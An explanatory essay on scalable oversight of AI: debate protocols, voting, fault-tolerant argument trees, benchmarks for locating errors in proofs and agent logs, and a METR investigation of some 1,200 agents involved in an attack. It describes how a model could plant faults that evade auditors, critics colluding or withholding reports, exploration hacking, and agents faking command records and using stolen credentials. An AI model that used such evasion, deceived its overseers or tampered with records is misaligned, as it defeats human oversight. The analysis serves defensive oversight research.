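In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first full test of prover-estimator debate with language models. They used reading-comprehension questions about passages often several thousand words long. Both players began as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and larger commercial models judged the final claims. They trained the estimator at every step to give accurate probabilities and updated the prover after every fifth step, for up to 100 steps.

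Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, though the largest took four days to train for 120 steps. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims drifted away from the original question. The estimator stayed close to 50% at every level, even though it was given the passage.

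Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural, because rewards that favour honesty in equilibrium may not lead training to that equilibrium. Small model size seems at least as likely an explanation, since these models could barely split a question coherently. Guan and Hou say the result doesn't refute the theory. They kept the trees shallow and planted no hidden flaws, so their experiment doesn't test obfuscation.

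Other work on debate is more encouraging but addresses different questions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained models on mathematics problems using rewards from an AI judge. When they trained a single model this way, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's accuracy soon peaked and fell. With debate, scores and accuracy could rise together. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which one model advises the judge unopposed. Debate helped only if the judge was above a certain level of ability.

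Irving wrote in 2025 that the experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and that his team hoped to build datasets that would test for them. Barnes wanted tests with well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate. She wanted to measure whether those judges reach the right answer very reliably, rather than whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

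## Does one faulty node change the final answer?

Christiano pointed out in 2016 that combining many agents multiplies the chance of failure. If each of ten agents has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, and one bad agent is enough to spoil their joint answer, the team fails almost 10% of the time. In a tree of 1,111,111 nodes, there would be a 67% chance of at least one failure even if each node failed only once in a million times.

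An auditor can tolerate a faulty node if it doesn't change the tree's final answer. In the vaccine tree, the saboteur's figure of 1,400 people changed the answer from no to yes. If the saboteur had written 2,600, the answer would still have been no, because 2,600 people need 5,200 doses and the clinic has 5,000.

### Outvoting a bad agent

Christiano's remedy, which he calls reliability amplification, is to give the same job to several agents. Three agents discuss a question and each proposes an answer. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

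Suppose each of the three agents is bad with probability δ. The probability that two or more are bad is about 3δ², or 0.03% when δ is 1%. The harder case is a single bad agent, which has a probability of about 3δ. Picking a proposal at random would then give the bad answer a third of the time, so the overall failure rate would still be about δ. Voting therefore helps only if good agents recognise good answers more often than chance.

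At best, two good agents always outvote a bad one. A team of ten fails with probability of about 10δ, so three such teams that vote on the answer fail with probability of about

$$3 \times (10\delta)^2 = 300\,\delta^2.$$

This is smaller than δ if δ is below 1/300. Developers could then alternate between splitting questions and voting, and the system would become more reliable with each round. At δ = 1%, the failure rate would rise to about 2.6% after one round.

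The scheme needs agents that fail independently, but three copies of one model may all fail on the same question. Christiano addresses such questions separately, through security amplification, which aims to make them harder for an attacker to find. Good agents must also be able to agree. If each agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one, and the agents with good answers can't agree on one, voting can't push the failure rate below 1%.

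Christiano acknowledges that the scheme fails if the bad agent is much stronger than the others. The bad agent could steer them towards a proposal whose flaws are too subtle for them to notice. Using three agents also roughly triples the chance that at least one is bad, so voting could make things worse.

Against accidents, voting can work extremely well. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and their system got every move right. It gives each move its own model call and repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a call is right with probability p and has only one rival answer, the vote picks the right answer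 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

At p = 99%, a system that made one call per move would typically fail after about 100 moves. Requiring a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right. Requiring a lead of four raises that to 99% and takes slightly more than four calls per move. The system also discards badly formatted responses, because a formatting error may be a sign of faulty reasoning that several samples share.

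Meyerson and colleagues assume that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If each sample is right 40% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, waiting for a lead of four votes picks the right answer only 16% of the time, which is worse than using a single sample. A model can deliberately plant a fault by giving the same wrong answer in every sample for one chosen move, which makes the vote unanimous. To prevent this, the votes would have to come from different models that have no reason to plant the same fault.

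### How many lies does a wrong answer need?

The final answer can also survive a fault because of how the tree combines subanswers. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published studies support it, and 66 of them do. A mistake about one study wouldn't change the answer. Li and colleagues measure this tolerance with the fractional block sensitivity ρ, which determines how well their lottery works.

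Take a rule f that turns n yes-or-no subanswers into one yes-or-no answer. A sensitive block B is a set of subanswers such that changing all of them at once changes the result. For a given set of subanswers, ρ is the solution to a linear program that gives each sensitive block a weight w_B:

$$\rho=\max\sum_{B} w_B \quad\text{subject to}\quad w_B\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{B\ni i} w_B\le 1 \;\text{ for every } i.$$

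This program describes a liar who wants to avoid detection. If the liar picks block B with probability w_B/ρ and lies about everything in it, the result always changes, but each subanswer is false with probability at most 1/ρ.

A second program describes a checker who gives each subanswer a weight t_i:

$$\rho=\min\sum_{i} t_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad t_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{i\in B} t_i\ge 1 \;\text{ for every sensitive block } B.$$

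If the checker picks subanswer i with probability t_i/ρ, it has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one from any given sensitive block. By a standard theorem, both programs have the same optimal value, so with one check the checker can guarantee a 1/ρ chance of finding a lie, and the liar can stop any checker from guaranteeing more.

Suppose the final answer is true exactly when all n subanswers are true, and the liar claims that they all are. Changing any one subanswer then changes the final answer, so each subanswer is a sensitive block on its own. A weight of 1 on each satisfies both programs, so ρ = n.

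When 66 of 99 studies are in favour, the majority is lost once support falls to 49, so a sensitive block must include at least 17 of the 66. The checker can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.88. The liar reaches the same total by spreading the weight evenly over all sets of 17 supporting studies. As the number of studies grows with the same share in favour, ρ approaches 4, its value in the drug example.

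ρ depends on the margin as much as on the rule. If only 50 of the 99 studies support the claim, changing one is enough to change the answer, and ρ is 50. If all 99 support it, ρ is 1.98. If a single supporting study is enough to prove the claim, ρ is 1, because the checker only has to read one study that supposedly supports it.

### A lottery that follows the lie

The debate protocol of Li and colleagues uses the checker's weights to choose a path.

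1. Alice answers a question, splits it into q subquestions and answers those too. Everyone has agreed on a combining rule beforehand. If the rule doesn't turn her subanswers into her answer, she loses.
2. Bob solves the checker's program for her subanswers. If the solution is larger than an agreed limit ρ, her argument is too sensitive and she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks subquestion i with probability t_i divided by the sum of all the weights. The debate continues from there.
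4. After d levels, a person answers the question that Bob has reached. Alice loses if her answer was different.

To see why this catches lies, suppose Alice's answer to the current question is wrong, and let B be the set of subquestions she answered wrongly. B can't be empty, because the combining rule gives the right answer whenever all the subanswers are right. Correcting everything in B would change the rule's result, so B is a sensitive block. Its weights therefore add up to at least 1, while all the weights together add up to at most ρ:

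$$\Pr[\text{Bob picks from } B]=\frac{\sum_{i\in B}t_i}{\sum_j t_j}\ge\frac{1}{\rho}.$$

So if Alice's answer is wrong at one level, Bob reaches another wrong answer at the next level with probability at least 1/ρ, unless she has already failed one of the checks and lost. Over d levels,

$$\Pr[\text{Alice loses}]\ge\rho^{-d}.$$

An honest Alice always wins if she can answer every subquestion and find splits that stay within the limit. A dishonest Alice gains nothing by exaggerating. If only 49 studies support her claim, saying that all 99 do would bring ρ down to 1.98, but she would be lying about 50 of them, and Bob would pick one of those lies more than half the time.

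The proof relies heavily on the combining rule. A placer could tamper with the split instead of the answers, for example by leaving out the studies that oppose the claim. The rule may reject any split that people can't easily verify, in which case Alice loses, but somebody still has to recognise a bad split.

### The limit on black-box checking

Li and colleagues put an exact figure on their limit for checkers that treat human judgement as a black box. Suppose that every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ and that all the leaf questions are different. A checker that reaches the right conclusion with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever people's verdicts turn out to be, must ask for at least

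$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d$$

verdicts.

The proof starts from an honest tree and a checker that asks about at most m leaves. At the top, the liar picks a sensitive block of branches that gets at most 1/ρ of the checker's questions; there is always one. The liar does the same inside each of those branches, and after d levels has a set of leaves that gets at most ρ^(−d) of the questions. Changing people's verdicts on those leaves reverses the answer at the top, but the checker sees no difference unless it asks about one of them, which happens with probability at most mρ^(−d). To be right with probability at least 1 − ε on both the honest tree and the changed one, the checker has to notice the change with probability at least 1 − 2ε, so m must be at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d.

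This holds even if the checker can see the whole tree, choose each question based on earlier verdicts and get help from an honest Bob.

If the running example is a conjunctive tree, ρ is 10 and d is 6. With ε = 0.05, the checker needs at least 900,000 verdicts. With only 200, its chance of detecting the change is at most 0.02%. Reading 200 of the million leaves at random gives the same chance of finding one false leaf, so random spot-checks of the leaves are as good as any black-box method on such a tree.

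This limit on human work doesn't apply to a critic that can predict people's verdicts. The theorem assumes that a leaf's text gives no hint of how a person would judge it, but a critic can predict that a person will reject 1,400 when the register lists 4,100. Doubly-efficient debate and triage both rely on such predictions. The bound still applies to the total number of verdicts, but nearly all of them now take no human time. To defeat these methods, the placer needs a fault that people would recognise but the model wouldn't expect them to reject.

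Li and colleagues conclude that better debate protocols will need further assumptions about human judgement. They doubt that the most powerful techniques from classical proof systems will carry over, because using them would be like reading the code that produces a person's judgement.

### A tree that can absorb a fault

A tree with three levels below the top and 99 subquestions per node has 970,299 leaves, almost as many as the running example. In this example, every node's answer is decided by majority vote, and wherever Alice claims the answer is yes, she says 66 of the 99 subanswers are yes.

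If the true answer at the top is no, at least 17 of those 66 subanswers must be wrong. Each of them rests on at least 17 wrong subanswers of its own, and so on down to the leaves. Alice therefore has to lie about at least

$$17^3 = 4{,}913$$

leaves. If an auditor reads leaves at random, each review has about a 0.5% chance of finding one of these lies, and 200 reviews have a 64% chance. Bob's lottery does better because it follows only the branches that Alice says are true. Each run reaches a lie with probability (17/66)³, or 1.7%, and 200 runs have a 97% chance of catching her. Rounding ρ up to 4 gives 96%. The lottery avoids about 70% of the leaves, all of them in branches that Alice doesn't use to support her answer.

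A single planted fault anywhere below the top of this tree doesn't change the final answer. It only changes the count at the node above from 66 to 65 or 67, which is still a majority. Only a fault in the top node's own step could change the final answer, and the auditor can use one review to check that node. The chance of finding one faulty leaf is only about 0.02%, but the auditor has little reason to look for it.

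The running example can also tolerate faults if every node takes a majority vote, answering yes only when at least six of its ten subanswers are yes. The table shows how much this tolerance depends on the margin, using the minimum that Bob's lottery guarantees with 200 reviews.

| Rule at every node | Subanswers Alice calls true | ρ | Fewest false leaves that change the top answer | Chance of catching her |
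|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 10 of 10 | 2 | 15,625 | 96% |
| Majority | 9 of 10 | 2.25 | 4,096 | 79% |
| Majority | 8 of 10 | 2.67 | 729 | 43% |
| Majority | 7 of 10 | 3.5 | 64 | 10% |
| Majority | 6 of 10 | 6 | 1 | 0.43% |
| All must be true | 10 of 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.02% |

With seven of ten in favour, one false leaf is harmless, but someone who can plant 64 false leaves in the right places escapes detection about 90% of the time. An auditor who relies on the tree to absorb faults therefore needs a reason to think that only a few can be planted.

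The location of the redundancy also matters. Suppose every leaf of the conjunctive tree rests on 99 sources, with 66 of them in the majority. One false source no longer changes the answer, because the placer would need 17 under the same leaf. But a placer who can manage 17 is even harder to catch than before, because a review has to land on the right leaf out of a million and then on one of its false sources. With 200 reviews, the chance of catching one is only about 0.005%.

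All these counts treat the leaves as separate facts. If thousands of leaves rely on the same dataset, falsifying that dataset alone could change the top answer. Bob's lottery would still pick the affected leaves as often as before, but a reader who trusts the dataset once will probably trust it every time, so repeating the lottery wouldn't help much.

### Should the auditor reject sensitive trees?

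A single planted fault below the top is dangerous only in a sensitive tree, so the auditor could refuse to rely on such trees. Li and colleagues consider this natural because people should be very suspicious of an argument that depends on fuzzy judgement at every step and fails if one judgement is wrong.

Honest mistakes support their case, because if people misjudge 1% of leaves, a conjunctive tree with a million leaves will almost certainly contain a mistake. The tree with 99 subquestions per node is much less sensitive to mistakes. If people misjudge one leaf in ten at random, the count at a node just above the leaves with 66 true subanswers will still average about 63, and the chance that it falls below 50 is well under one in 10,000.

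Under a strict limit, Alice also loses some debates in which she is right. If 50 of 99 studies really do support her claim, for example, she can't defend it. The rule would also exclude the long proofs that Barnes worried about, and many arguments that a system is safe, because a system may be unsafe if any one of its parts is.

Some of these arguments don't need human judgement at every step. A solution to the Towers of Hanoi can be a conjunctive argument with more than a million steps, but a short program can check them all. An auditor could accept sensitive trees of this kind and reject only those that depend on people's judgement of many separate steps.

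With a small budget, though, the limit on ρ has to be very strict. For 200 runs of the lottery to guarantee a 95% chance of catching a lie, ρ^d can be at most about 67. This means ρ can be at most about 4 in a tree with three levels, and about 2 in a tree with six. Only the unanimous tree in the table above meets this limit. Ten times as many runs would raise the limit for six levels only from about 2 to 3.

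Alice can make her argument easier to accept by using fewer levels or finding more independent evidence. If she can't, rejecting the tree still makes sense before an irreversible decision. For everyday decisions, rejecting it would waste too much useful work, and critics and triage are more likely to find the fault.

### Proofs without an opponent

If a tree can tolerate enough errors, the auditor may not need a debate. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows how one untrusted AI, the prover, can convince a person that a long computation is correct. Chen, Kalai and Xi worry that debate requires two equally capable models, at least one of which is truthful.

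The main condition is that the computation is robust at level γ, meaning that its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction γ of the human answers are wrong. The definition accounts for knock-on effects, since one wrong answer can change which questions are asked later.

The most efficient version for robust computations has three parts. The prover first commits to a complete record of questions and answers by sending a short cryptographic fingerprint of it, and any later change to the record would no longer match. The prover then gives a short proof that the recorded answers really do lead to the claimed result. Finally, the verifier opens 2/γ entries at random and checks them against human judgement. If more than a share γ of the answers is wrong, the chance that every check misses is at most

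$$(1-\gamma)^{2/\gamma}<\frac{1}{e^2}\approx 13.5\%.$$

More checks would reduce this further. An auditor with 200 reviews gets this guarantee for a computation that can tolerate 1% wrong answers, however long the record is. The cryptography assumes a prover with realistic computing power. Chen and colleagues also give versions that hold against a prover with unlimited power, but these need more checks if later questions depend on earlier answers.

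These are random spot-checks with a proof that the rest of the record fits together. In the tree with 99 subquestions per node, about 0.5% of the leaves have to be wrong to change the answer at the top, so 200 checks catch a lie 64% of the time, as before. Bob's lottery reaches 97% because it can give more weight to the leaves that matter. Li and colleagues point out that this kind of robustness is a special case of a low ρ, in which the checker weights every answer equally. Neither method replaces the other. The single-prover method needs a fixed description of the whole computation at the start, whereas Alice can split her claims during the debate.

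An amplification tree may not be robust in this sense even if its leaves are. If a person combines the subanswers at the top, that one judgement can change the result. The auditor could review the top node directly or replace the person's judgement with a fixed rule, such as a majority vote.

The method doesn't reduce the checking needed for conjunctive trees, because the result depends on every answer being right and the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, who proved that not every computation that relies on outside answers can have a proof of this kind.

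Answers with a strong mathematical structure are an exception. If a polynomial of fairly low degree produces all the answers, the verifier needs to check only one answer, even if the computation isn't robust. Chen and colleagues suggest using this for databases, which a standard technique can turn into polynomials. A clinic's register might qualify, but the verifier would need a trustworthy way to evaluate the polynomial at points that don't correspond to real entries. Human judgement has no known structure of this kind.

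Chen and colleagues leave open which real oversight tasks are robust enough for their method. They suggest developers could make more tasks robust by rephrasing questions, or by taking the majority answer from several people. This should work well against careless mistakes, but much less well against a fault most readers would miss.

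## How often do models and people recognise and report a fault?

The earlier formulas left four numbers unspecified: how many faults readers miss, a critic's chance of picking the right branch, and a triage model's recall and false-alarm rate. Recent experiments give rough values for some of these. But most of the experiments used errors that models had made by accident, and in every test set the errors were far more common than one in a million.

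### The first wrong step in a proof

Mathematical proofs make a convenient test because experts can usually agree on where an argument goes wrong. The model reads a proof in numbered steps and either accepts it or names the earliest step that makes it unreliable. Naming a later error doesn't count, so the model has to find something like the planted fault rather than an error that follows from it. *FaithSieve* (2026), which traces this task back to the BIG-Bench Mistake benchmark, uses two scores. Binary accuracy measures how well a model tells valid proofs from invalid ones, while exact accuracy also requires the right step. Triage depends on exact accuracy, since knowing that a tree of a million nodes contains a fault doesn't help anyone choose which 200 to read.

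A model that scores well on one benchmark can score much lower on harder problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to judge individual steps, had the best score on an older benchmark, ProcessBench, at 78.3, but scored 37.3 on the same task in *Hard2Verify* (2025). *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes the newer benchmark as 200 proofs that leading AI models wrote for 80 olympiad and Putnam problems, with every step labelled right or wrong by people. The errors therefore occurred naturally, and nobody chose them to fool the checker.

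*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) comes closer to testing planted faults. It tested models on a small, hand-picked set of proofs, some of which presented false claims in a rigorous-looking form. Models that graded each proof as a whole often accepted these invalid proofs. A checker that verified one step at a time and traced the source of each outside fact rejected every invalid proof and failed to verify only three valid ones.

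This is encouraging for triage, because an amplification tree already consists of short steps with their inputs attached. But the set was too small to measure the false-alarm rates that matter here. Even a rate of three per thousand sound nodes would produce about 3,300 false alarms in the running example.

### The responsible step in an agent log

Logs from teams of AI agents are more like an amplification tree, because each agent builds on the others' work. The GPT-4o results on such logs came from Who&When, Zhang, Yin and colleagues' collection of 184 natural failures. The model has to find the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best methods in 2025 identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

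In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that these logs made the task harder than necessary because they recorded each agent's outputs but not its inputs. They logged both while running three agent systems on tasks such as web research and software repair. The faults arose naturally, and 220 of the 380 runs failed. The table shows how often each method correctly identified the faulty step, with and without access to the correct final answer.

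| Method | With the correct answer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 28.1% | 22.7% |
| Read one step at a time | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| Keep choosing the half that contains the error | 12.9% | 9.1% |
| Look up log entries as needed | 30.3% | 26.1% |
| Look up entries, then rerun suspect steps | 33.3% | 27.6% |

The right-hand column is closer to an auditor's position, because nobody knows the correct answer at the top of the tree. Removing the inputs and the description of the system cut the fourth method's accuracy from 30% to 17%. Operators should therefore log everything a node received and show it to reviewers.

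The timing of the error also mattered. In one system, models found 52% of the responsible steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that late errors leave visible signs, such as conflicting evidence, while a bad plan may not look wrong until later work has failed. A bad split near the top of a tree could be hard to spot for the same reason.

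If one agent makes a mistake and a second agent fails in its job of catching it, Chen, Wang and colleagues count the second agent's step as the responsible one. An auditor would also want to find the original mistake, so these scores don't measure exactly what an auditor needs.

Newer models still often fail to find the faulty step. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a different set of failed runs, and it named the right step 32.7% of the time overall and 11.8% of the time on coding tasks. Their own locator, a model trained on labelled failures, reached 63.3% overall. It processes earlier and later steps separately, because earlier steps help to show whether a step is wrong and later ones show what it caused. Training alone doesn't explain the gain, since two of the other trained models did no better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Some researchers in this field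 create data by injecting faults, and it is unclear how many of the faults in this test were natural.

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, try to separate the decisive error from the errors it causes. Their method starts at the visible failure and works back through the information that led to it. A model then labels where an error entered, which steps passed it on and which errors were later corrected. Finally, it considers up to four candidates for the decisive error and judges whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure.

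On Who&When, the method beat the previous best step-level accuracy by 3.45 percentage points on logs from the hand-built system and by 4.40 on logs from the automatically generated ones. The first gain is only about two more logs out of 58. The method also needs a visible failure to start from, and a tree with a plausible wrong answer doesn't have one.

### From logs to branches

The halving method gives a rough value for the critic's chance of picking the right branch. If it finds the right step in a log of L steps with probability a, its average success at each halving is about

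$$a^{1/\log_2 L}.$$

In two of the systems that Chen, Wang and colleagues tested, runs averaged about 20 and 29 model calls, and halving found the right step 14.1% and 13.2% of the time. This means each halving was right about 65% of the time, almost the same as the 64% for GPT-4o on the older logs. Without the correct final answer, the rate is about 60%.

Choosing one branch out of ten equals about 3.3 halvings. A critic that is right 65% of the time at each halving would pick the right branch about 24% of the time and reach the right leaf, six levels down, in about 0.02% of debates. That is about the same chance of finding the leaf as 200 random spot-checks would give. A critic that is right 60% of the time at each halving would reach it in 0.004% of debates.

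Like the GPT-4o results, this is probably too pessimistic for trees. For comparison, a locator that found the right one of 30 steps 63% of the time would choose the correct half about 91% of the time at each halving. With the same accuracy per halving on trees, it would pick the right branch 73% of the time and reach the faulty leaf in about 16% of debates. Until someone runs the experiment on actual trees, we won't know whether the real figure falls within this range or outside it.

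### How well do people do?

People also find this work slow and uncertain. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the 184 failures in Who&When, or 27 minutes per log, and Zhang, Yin and colleagues report that each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. For the newer logs, the annotators' agreement on the responsible step was 0.64 before discussion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Hard2Verify* took over 500 hours of human work for 200 proofs. At that rate, an auditor's 50 hours would cover about 20 proofs.

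These results don't give the recognition rate that the detection formula needs. The annotators knew that every log contained a natural failure, and for both sets of logs they settled disagreements by discussion. Their final verdict was then treated as the correct answer, so there was no separate answer to check it against. The results still suggest that assuming perfect recognition was too generous, as does OpenAI's work with critics, in which answers that people had rated flawless turned out to have substantial problems.

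Suppose a reader recognises the planted fault 70% of the time. With random checks, reading 200 nodes once is better than reading 100 nodes twice, because halving the number of nodes checked loses more detections than the second reading adds. Once a critic or triage model has narrowed the search to 100 suspects, reading those twice is better than reading another 100 nodes. A second reader raises the chance of recognition from 70% to 91% if the two readers' mistakes are independent.

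Readers will also reject some sound nodes. If they wrongly reject 1% of them, 200 random reviews will produce two false accusations on average and have a 0.018% chance of covering the real fault. Almost every accusation would be wrong, so the auditor would need to set aside some reviews to check accusations.

### Judges of debates

Experiments on debate usually measure whether the judge picks the right answer, so their results depend on both the critic's skill and the judge's. In Buhl and colleagues' summary of work up to 2024, debate improved accuracy in several experiments, with both people and models as debaters, when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. The benefit had not carried over to experiments where the debaters had little or no such advantage. In the 2026 comparison with consultancy, the judge also had to be good enough to benefit from debate.

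A critic in an audit has an information advantage, since it may have read the whole log while the judge sees seven nodes. But at the last node the judge sees everything relevant, and the critic's remaining advantage is skill. If that node is about chemistry and the judge knows none, the critic could lead the judge to the right node and still lose.

These experiments also typically make one debater defend a wrong answer, so every debate contains a planted fault. An auditor will mostly see sound trees, and a critic rewarded for successful objections has a reason to object to those too. Suppose one tree in a thousand contains a fault, the critic always finds it but also objects to every sound tree, and the judge wrongly upholds 5% of the objections to sound trees. The audit would then report about 50 false faults for every real one.

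### Reading 70,000 messages

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attempt to understand a record far too long for people to read in full. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. After the attack on Hugging Face, two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to make sense of over 70,000 messages and files from roughly 1,200 agents, and about 1,300 transcripts of those agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long.

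Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, often in large nested trees of sub-agents, so the investigators were relying on something like an amplification tree. In twelve sweeps, Sol searched all the transcripts for one type of behaviour at a time, such as deceiving people, and rated each find from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated finds and random samples of the rest, and wrote reports. The investigators read many messages themselves, as well as passages from many transcripts. Most of these passages were chosen by agents, and some were chosen at random.

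The investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. Triage by agents spared the investigators from reading the transcripts, but the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and for several sweeps the investigators had no time to use much of it.

The agents also missed things. An early sweep for deception missed that some of the agents under investigation had faked the records of their own commands. A later sweep specifically for tampering found this in 96 transcripts, but METR knows of several cases that it missed. In another check, the investigators' search found who wrote three of 15 messages, and a more detailed search of the same transcripts by OpenAI found who wrote six. The first search therefore had a recall of at most 50%, though the sample was very small.

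These faults occurred naturally and were common, since about 700 agents took part in the attack. METR is much less confident about rare events. It says its scans for attempts to evade detection can't rule out much clearer examples, especially if there were only a few.

Random sampling worked well for checking whether the transcripts were complete. Agents traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to a likely author in the transcripts, so the transcripts can't have been missing many authors.

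Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent-sounding description, and Sol's report didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second Sol agent to review the case, it made the error worse by saying that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious.

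METR believes that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that an investigation without AI would have been impossible in the time available. It also says its method wasn't robust to lying by Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies, but they aren't confident they would have noticed any.

### Why these scores may not carry over

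In many of these tests, the model was told that something had gone wrong, which an auditor can't assume. When the task is to name one step in a failed log, the model isn't penalised if it would also flag sound steps in other logs. In an audit, those false alarms would use up reviews.

Common measures can hide this problem. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* reports a checker's recall and its precision, which is the share of flagged steps that really are wrong. If a fraction π of steps is wrong, precision is

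$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f},$$

where r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate. Suppose one step in ten is wrong, and a checker has 80% recall and 90% precision. These sound like excellent results, but they imply a false-alarm rate of about 1%. In a tree with a single fault among 1,111,111 nodes, the same checker would flag about 11,000 sound nodes, and only about one flag in 14,000 would be real.

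Showing that a checker's false-alarm rate is below the target of one in 5,556 would take a much larger test. By the rule of three, an auditor could be 95% confident of this only if the checker raised no false alarms on about 16,700 nodes known to be sound. At 15 minutes per node, labelling them would take one person about two years.

Recall is easier to test, because the auditor can plant faults and count how many the checker finds. If the checker finds all of 300 planted faults, its recall on faults of that kind is probably at least 99%. But the placer will look for a fault of some other kind. Average recall on natural errors is even less informative, because those errors tend to occur where models are careless or confused, not where the checker is weakest. Recall can vary widely around an average even when nobody is trying to exploit the variation, as the gap between 8% for early errors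 and 52% for late ones shows.

### Shared blind spots and collusion

A model can have the right information and still fail to report it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) asked small models to recall a value from earlier in a prompt. In some trials where one model gave the wrong value, a simple classifier trained on its activations recovered the right one 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. In one test, repeating the right value near the question raised the model's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. These were artificial tasks with no faults to find, so the results are weak evidence of how often triage would fail this way. They do suggest putting a node's source close to its answer, and possibly reading the triage model's activations as well as its verdict.

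A shared blind spot is harder to fix, because the critic or triage model doesn't recognise the fault at all. Getting a fault past five trusted models took about three million drafts when their mistakes were independent. If 1% of faults get past all five, it takes only about 100. Critics with different training, or tools that don't rely on a model's judgement, would reduce the overlap in their blind spots. The auditor can measure this overlap on test faults, but can't be sure that they include the kind the placer will use.

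Collusion means that the critic recognises the fault but does not report it. This could happen without any messages between the critic and the placer. If they are copies of one model and both have the goal of leaving faults uncorrected, each can predict that the other will cooperate.

The usual way to discourage collusion is to make training zero-sum, so that the critic gains whatever the placer loses. A critic that hides a fault then gives up a reward, and the placer cannot make up the loss within the game. Over many rounds, training should favour critics that report the faults they find. This is a good argument against ordinary collusion, in which both sides expect to score more by cooperating.

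Zero-sum rewards are a weaker safeguard against models with goals besides the score, because training models on opposing rewards doesn't guarantee that they will have opposing goals. A critic could also report nearly every fault but withhold those in one important tree. If that tree is one in a million, the omission barely changes the critic's average reward, so training does little to correct it.

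Training also can't reward a report that the critic never tries to make. A model may avoid certain successful strategies so that training won't reinforce them, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. If a critic reports a type of fault only once in a million rounds, 100,000 rounds of training have less than a 10% chance of rewarding such a report.

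Buhl and colleagues suggest, as one test, continuing to train the estimator, Bob, while leaving the prover, Alice, unchanged. If Alice's reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that the earlier training hadn't missed much. They also suggest using a trusted model to estimate how well a debater should be able to do, or looking inside the model for signs that it is holding back. They are optimistic about this research but acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees.
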